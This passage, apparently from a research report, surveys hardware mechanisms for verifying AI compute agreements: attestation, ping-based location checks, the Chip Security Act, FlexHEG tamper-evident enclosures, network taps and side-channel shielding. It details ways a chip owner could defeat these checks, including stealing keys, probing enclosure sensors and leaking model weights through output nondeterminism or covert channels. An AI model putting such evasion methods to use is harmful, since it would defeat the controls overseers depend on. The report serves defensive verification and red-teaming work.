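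The public bounty covers two software packages and no chips. It also excludes attacks that require physical access, as does the unpaid programme through which NVIDIA accepts reports about its chips. Someone who found an attack like TEE.fail on an NVIDIA chip could therefore expect no payment from either programme. The private programmes may cover more, but their terms are not public.

### Phones and physical guarding

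Baker and colleagues also give an example of security improving, which is secure boot on iPhones. In the early and mid-2010s, people often got around it, a practice known as jailbreaking. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose operating system had not been updated for several years. The comparison is useful because jailbreakers usually own the phone they attack, as a Prover would own its chips. However, a government may have secret methods, and the Prover could delay security updates unless the agreement required them.

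Physical guarding is the more direct answer to TEE.fail, because the attacker has to attach equipment to the server, which a camera or an inspector might notice. RAND suggests tamper-evident cameras for this purpose. But a stolen key can remain useful after the equipment is removed, so guarding may come too late if the Prover has already had the machines to itself. Sakurai suggests that, when organisations install a machine, they could reset any stored data that would help someone forge reports later. The Verifier would have to supervise that reset and then watch the servers continuously.

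This protection complicates RAND's plan to use several independent layers. If the chips' reports are credible only while the cameras work, a Prover who defeats the cameras may also defeat the reports. Baker and colleagues, however, leave open the possibility that existing on-chip features are secure enough despite their problems.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification, which could help a Verifier notice chips moving to an undeclared data centre, is close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States. In the version based on "pings", a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

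d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive early.

The method depends on the same kind of secret key as attestation. If someone stole the key, a device near the server could use it to answer for a chip on another continent. The firmware must also protect the key and answer only for its own chip. Even a truthful reply doesn't show what the chip is computing.

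The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have the US Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips before export. Legis1 reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 and that the department would have 180 days from enactment to introduce the requirement. The bill is meant to curb smuggling to China, not to verify a treaty. Under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), exporters could also satisfy the requirement with on-site audits or certifications from US-headquartered companies that keep control of the chips, so the chips would not necessarily need a new security feature.

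In July 2026 the bill was expected to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Congress was still considering the location requirement (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

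In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA staff privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if Foster is right, the tracking system may be easy to deceive. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a summary of the bill as introduced, lists reports of tampering and an assessment of further security mechanisms, but no independent red teaming.

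NVIDIA opposes mandatory tracking but has developed software that gives operators a rough location for their Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The software is optional and estimates location from network and system data, Parameter reports. It may help an honest company keep track of its equipment, but an owner who wants to hide chips can choose not to install it. There is no known independent test of the software against a dishonest owner.

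## What have FlexHEG and similar projects built and tested?

Some researchers have designed hardware specifically for agreements between rivals, where the owner of the chips is the likely attacker. The most ambitious design is FlexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the concept, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed it into a full proposal.

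### What happens inside the enclosure

A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small separate computer, the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the enclosure passes a checkpoint where the guarantee processor can read it. The processor compares the data with the agreed rules and signs a short statement of the result. For example, the statement could confirm that a training run stayed below a computing limit without revealing how much computing it used. If the parties want enforcement as well as evidence, the processor can also block work that breaks the rules. A group of states could vote on changes to those rules, and a chip would stop working if its owner failed to install the update.

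A limit on computing is hard to check because thousands of chips share the work. Petrie and Aarne show that a single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000. FlexHEG would instead attach a list to the data, with one entry for each chip that contributed, and the receiving processor would keep the highest figure for each chip. Chip A's entry would stay at 2,000 and chip B's at 1,000, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange.

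A Prover could still try to take a half-trained model out of the system and bring it back as new data with an operation count of zero. To prevent this, an auditor could vouch for the origin of incoming data, or the device could delay data of unexplained origin. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the delay three months, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need ten stages, and the nine waits between them would take more than two years.

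Petrie and Aarne also propose that the guarantee processor check that the chip did the work it reports by repeating a sample of the calculations. They would like the processor to have as much computing power as one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the chip's total. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would also take roughly 3 percent of the H100's computing power.

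These costs may be acceptable, but the most secure option, building the guarantee processor into the AI chip, would be slow to take effect. Such chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest starting with the network card, which other companies could modify or replace.

### How an enclosure detects a breach

If someone can open the enclosure unnoticed, its signed statements can't be trusted. Designers can line the walls with a conductive mesh and keep measuring its resistance or capacitance, which change when the mesh breaks. They can also fill the enclosure with radio waves and measure the response, which changes if a tool enters or a part moves. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, the researchers behind one radio prototype had tested it only with metal probes. A determined attacker might copy or simulate the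 enclosure's radio environment to learn how the sensor reacts, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025). A state with many sample enclosures would be well placed to do this.

In another method, called a "physically unclonable function", the device measures small electrical irregularities in the mesh, which are unique to each enclosure, and calculates a secret key from them. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign a report. This method needs no battery, whereas active sensors need one to keep working when someone unplugs the chip. But calculating the key can take seconds, and the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds, so a secure enclosure would probably need active sensors too.

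Losing the key is enough to stop false reports, but making the chip itself unusable is harder. The device could send a damaging voltage into the chip, or trigger thousands of tiny one-way fuses if the manufacturer had built them in. Encrypting the chip's firmware with the key would be less destructive, but then a single leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every chip.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

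An NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the wall that keeps attackers out. A barrier between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to cross the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path into the enclosure, or a closed loop of coolant that gives up its heat at the wall.

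Repairs are easier to plan for with small enclosures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 that suggest one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a single sealed chip would run for nearly six years between failures, but a sealed rack of 72 would have one about every 29 days. Not every failure would require someone to open the rack, and the rack could carry spare chips. Spares would work better in NVIDIA's 72-chip rack, where central switches connect the chips, than in Google's grid layout, where one dead chip disrupts the routing.

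Large enclosures are quicker to develop because engineers can build them to standard rack dimensions and don't have to tailor them as closely to a particular chip. However, an attacker who opens one gets access to every chip inside, and a false alarm could destroy all 72 chips at once. More sensitive detectors would catch more intruders, but vibration and temperature changes in a working data centre would also set off more false alarms. False alarms matter less if an agreement needs only evidence of tampering, because they would then lead to an inspection instead of destroying chips.

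Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat but that states can probably do it. They can't readily estimate the cost per device. In a talk called *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) considered software without exploitable bugs clearly achievable but called securing hardware against physical attack "less clearly possible". Every FlexHEG statement depends on the enclosure, so the missing cost estimate matters more than any of the unfinished software.

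### The roadmap and what followed

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside organisation would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working FlexHEG. Their figures for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, including 2 to 10 for a tamper-evident enclosure. They wanted evidence that the enclosure was secure, "ideally with red-team testing". Their target of having the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 left almost no room for delay, because they expected deployment to take two to four years even if the system proved easy to fit to existing hardware.

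The known funding is near the bottom of that range. In 2024 three funders planned to give $4.1 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The largest recommended grants were $1.34 million to Earendil, for two projects on security layers and standards, and $1.23 million to the engineering company Amodo Design. The next largest were $512,000 to the University of Southern California and $461,000 to TamperSec, which develops enclosures. Smaller grants were recommended for Oregon State University, Worcester Polytechnic Institute with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and two AI research organisations.

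In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced another $2 million to $10 million, but for a wider range of hardware, including location checks. It invited proposals for adversarial testing and considered funding a dedicated organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years.

The published results are modest. By April 2025, a FlexHEG prototype had measured a chip's power use in detail, which is much less than reading and checking its data. In a recruitment post, Jonathan H (Jonathan Happel) wrote that TamperSec's enclosure "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips". The post advertised jobs in design and prototyping but gave no test results. *AI Chip Enclosures*, an early plan for a startup, similarly promised a layer around the chip that no attacker could penetrate, remove or reproduce undetected. As of December 2026, no independent test of either claim appears to be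 public.

One tamper response, destroying the GPU, has more concrete results. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Mehmet Sencan, 2025) describes eight attempts, supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The set-up changed between trials, so they don't measure how reliable any one version is. If a version succeeds in its only trial, its true success rate could still be as low as 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The GPU was an older model, the P100, and the experimenters triggered the destruction themselves, so the trials didn't test whether a sensor would detect tampering and react in time. A product like this would also need safety certification before anyone could ship or install it.

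*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) has since proposed a way to restrict chips that depends less on a sealed box. Each chip would contain thousands of security blocks that independently check for a valid licence, so defeating a few would achieve little. The blocks need only standard circuit components, but the design has not been built and would work only in newly made chips.

### Monitoring the links instead

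Cankaya and colleagues don't assume that the AI chips can be trusted. They propose monitoring every data link between a cluster and the outside world, reasoning that secret work is of little use if its results can't get out.

A passive optical splitter on a link copies the traffic by sending part of the light down a second fibre. The simplest splitters are strands of glass fused together, so inspectors from both sides can check them under a microscope. A tap then hashes each batch of traffic into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The Verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the Prover keeps the data. Later, the Verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the Prover must feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers in its own data centre. These computers check that the data matches the fingerprints, re-run the declared work and report whether it complied.

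Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A splitter on the tap's output lets the Prover confirm that the tap sends out only correct fingerprints. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends at least three separate computer systems for the audit, one from each side and one from a third party, which must agree before any result leaves. Cankaya says nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

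Fingerprints also reduce the amount of data a tap has to store. A fast network card handles 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. If it kept only a 32-byte fingerprint for each megabyte (a batch size made up for this example), the drive would take about three and a half days to fill. The Prover would still have to store the original data or be able to regenerate it.

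The outer links carry much less data. Eight racks serving customers need only single-digit gigabits per second, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). At five gigabits per second, even a complete recording would take 27 minutes to fill the drive.

Large training runs are harder to monitor because chips in different racks exchange huge amounts of data. A sensor could sample this traffic by switching at random between many internal links. But a tap between racks misses the traffic within each rack, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Amodo Design is still investigating whether passive splitters work at the speed of these links. Its other early work includes a comparison of tap technologies and first experiments in verifiably wiping a machine's memory.

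### Covert channels

A Prover could hide results in traffic that looks normal, for instance in spare fields or in the timing of data packets. Cankaya and colleagues would overwrite the spare fields, using random numbers that both sides help to generate, and release packets on a fixed schedule. The AI system's answers are a bigger problem. Re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, and the permitted differences could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be

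200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which could carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The main remedy is software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software, reportedly with little loss of speed.

The Prover might also avoid the taps and send data by radio, by sound, or along power cables and cooling pipes. MIRI proposes to limit these channels without trying to block every bit. The most that a channel can carry is

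C = B × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S ÷ N)

where C is in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in hertz, and S and N are the power of the signal and the noise. Shielding and filters weaken the signal, jammers add noise, and sensors force the Prover to transmit faintly. To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

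Leaking a model with 70 billion parameters at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second. This limit is therefore strict enough for catching secret AI work but not for protecting small secrets. So Cankaya wants much stricter shielding around the audit computers, where even a few leaked bits could matter.

MIRI estimates that the shielding parts for eight racks worth $32 million would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' value. That excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The estimate is based on three weeks of desk research and is uncertain, especially for power filters. The worst-case leak through AI output is thousands of times larger than the leak this shielding would permit,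 so making the output repeatable should come before shielding.

### What a red team should try to disprove

Cankaya and colleagues have run their traffic-cleaning method only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre is about 2,500 times faster. Speed may not be the main obstacle, since other researchers have reprogrammed a network switch to do similar cleaning on 100-gigabit links. But the complete device, with its fingerprints and cross-checks, exists only as a design.

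| Part | What exists | Claim to try to disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure and sensors | Designs and company development; no published attack results on an AI chip enclosure | Nobody can reach the chip without leaving signs or setting off a sensor |
| Destructive response | Eight trials on an older GPU | Sensor and response together act before an attacker gets a key or a usable chip |
| Guarantee processor | A design and a power-measuring prototype | The chip can't do significant work that the processor fails to count |
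| Network tap | Components from other uses; a software simulation | The Prover can't send more than the agreed amount of hidden data, and the Verifier can't extract secrets |
| Shielding | Commercial parts and a desk study | No other route carries more than a few thousand bits per second |

The most useful result for the enclosure would be the cost of each successful break-in, which is still missing. The tap is probably the easiest to test soon. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration could use one AI server, one tap and one checking server, and would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. One group could then control the AI server and try to send a known file to an outside receiver, while the organisers count how many bits arrive.

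The same equipment should also run honest work for long periods, because a mismatched fingerprint may come from a software fault or a single corrupted bit rather than from cheating. Cankaya warns that a Prover could blame real cheating on such faults, and that an agreement would collapse if the Verifier treated every fault as cheating. The red team should have copies of the system to practise on, as a state would.
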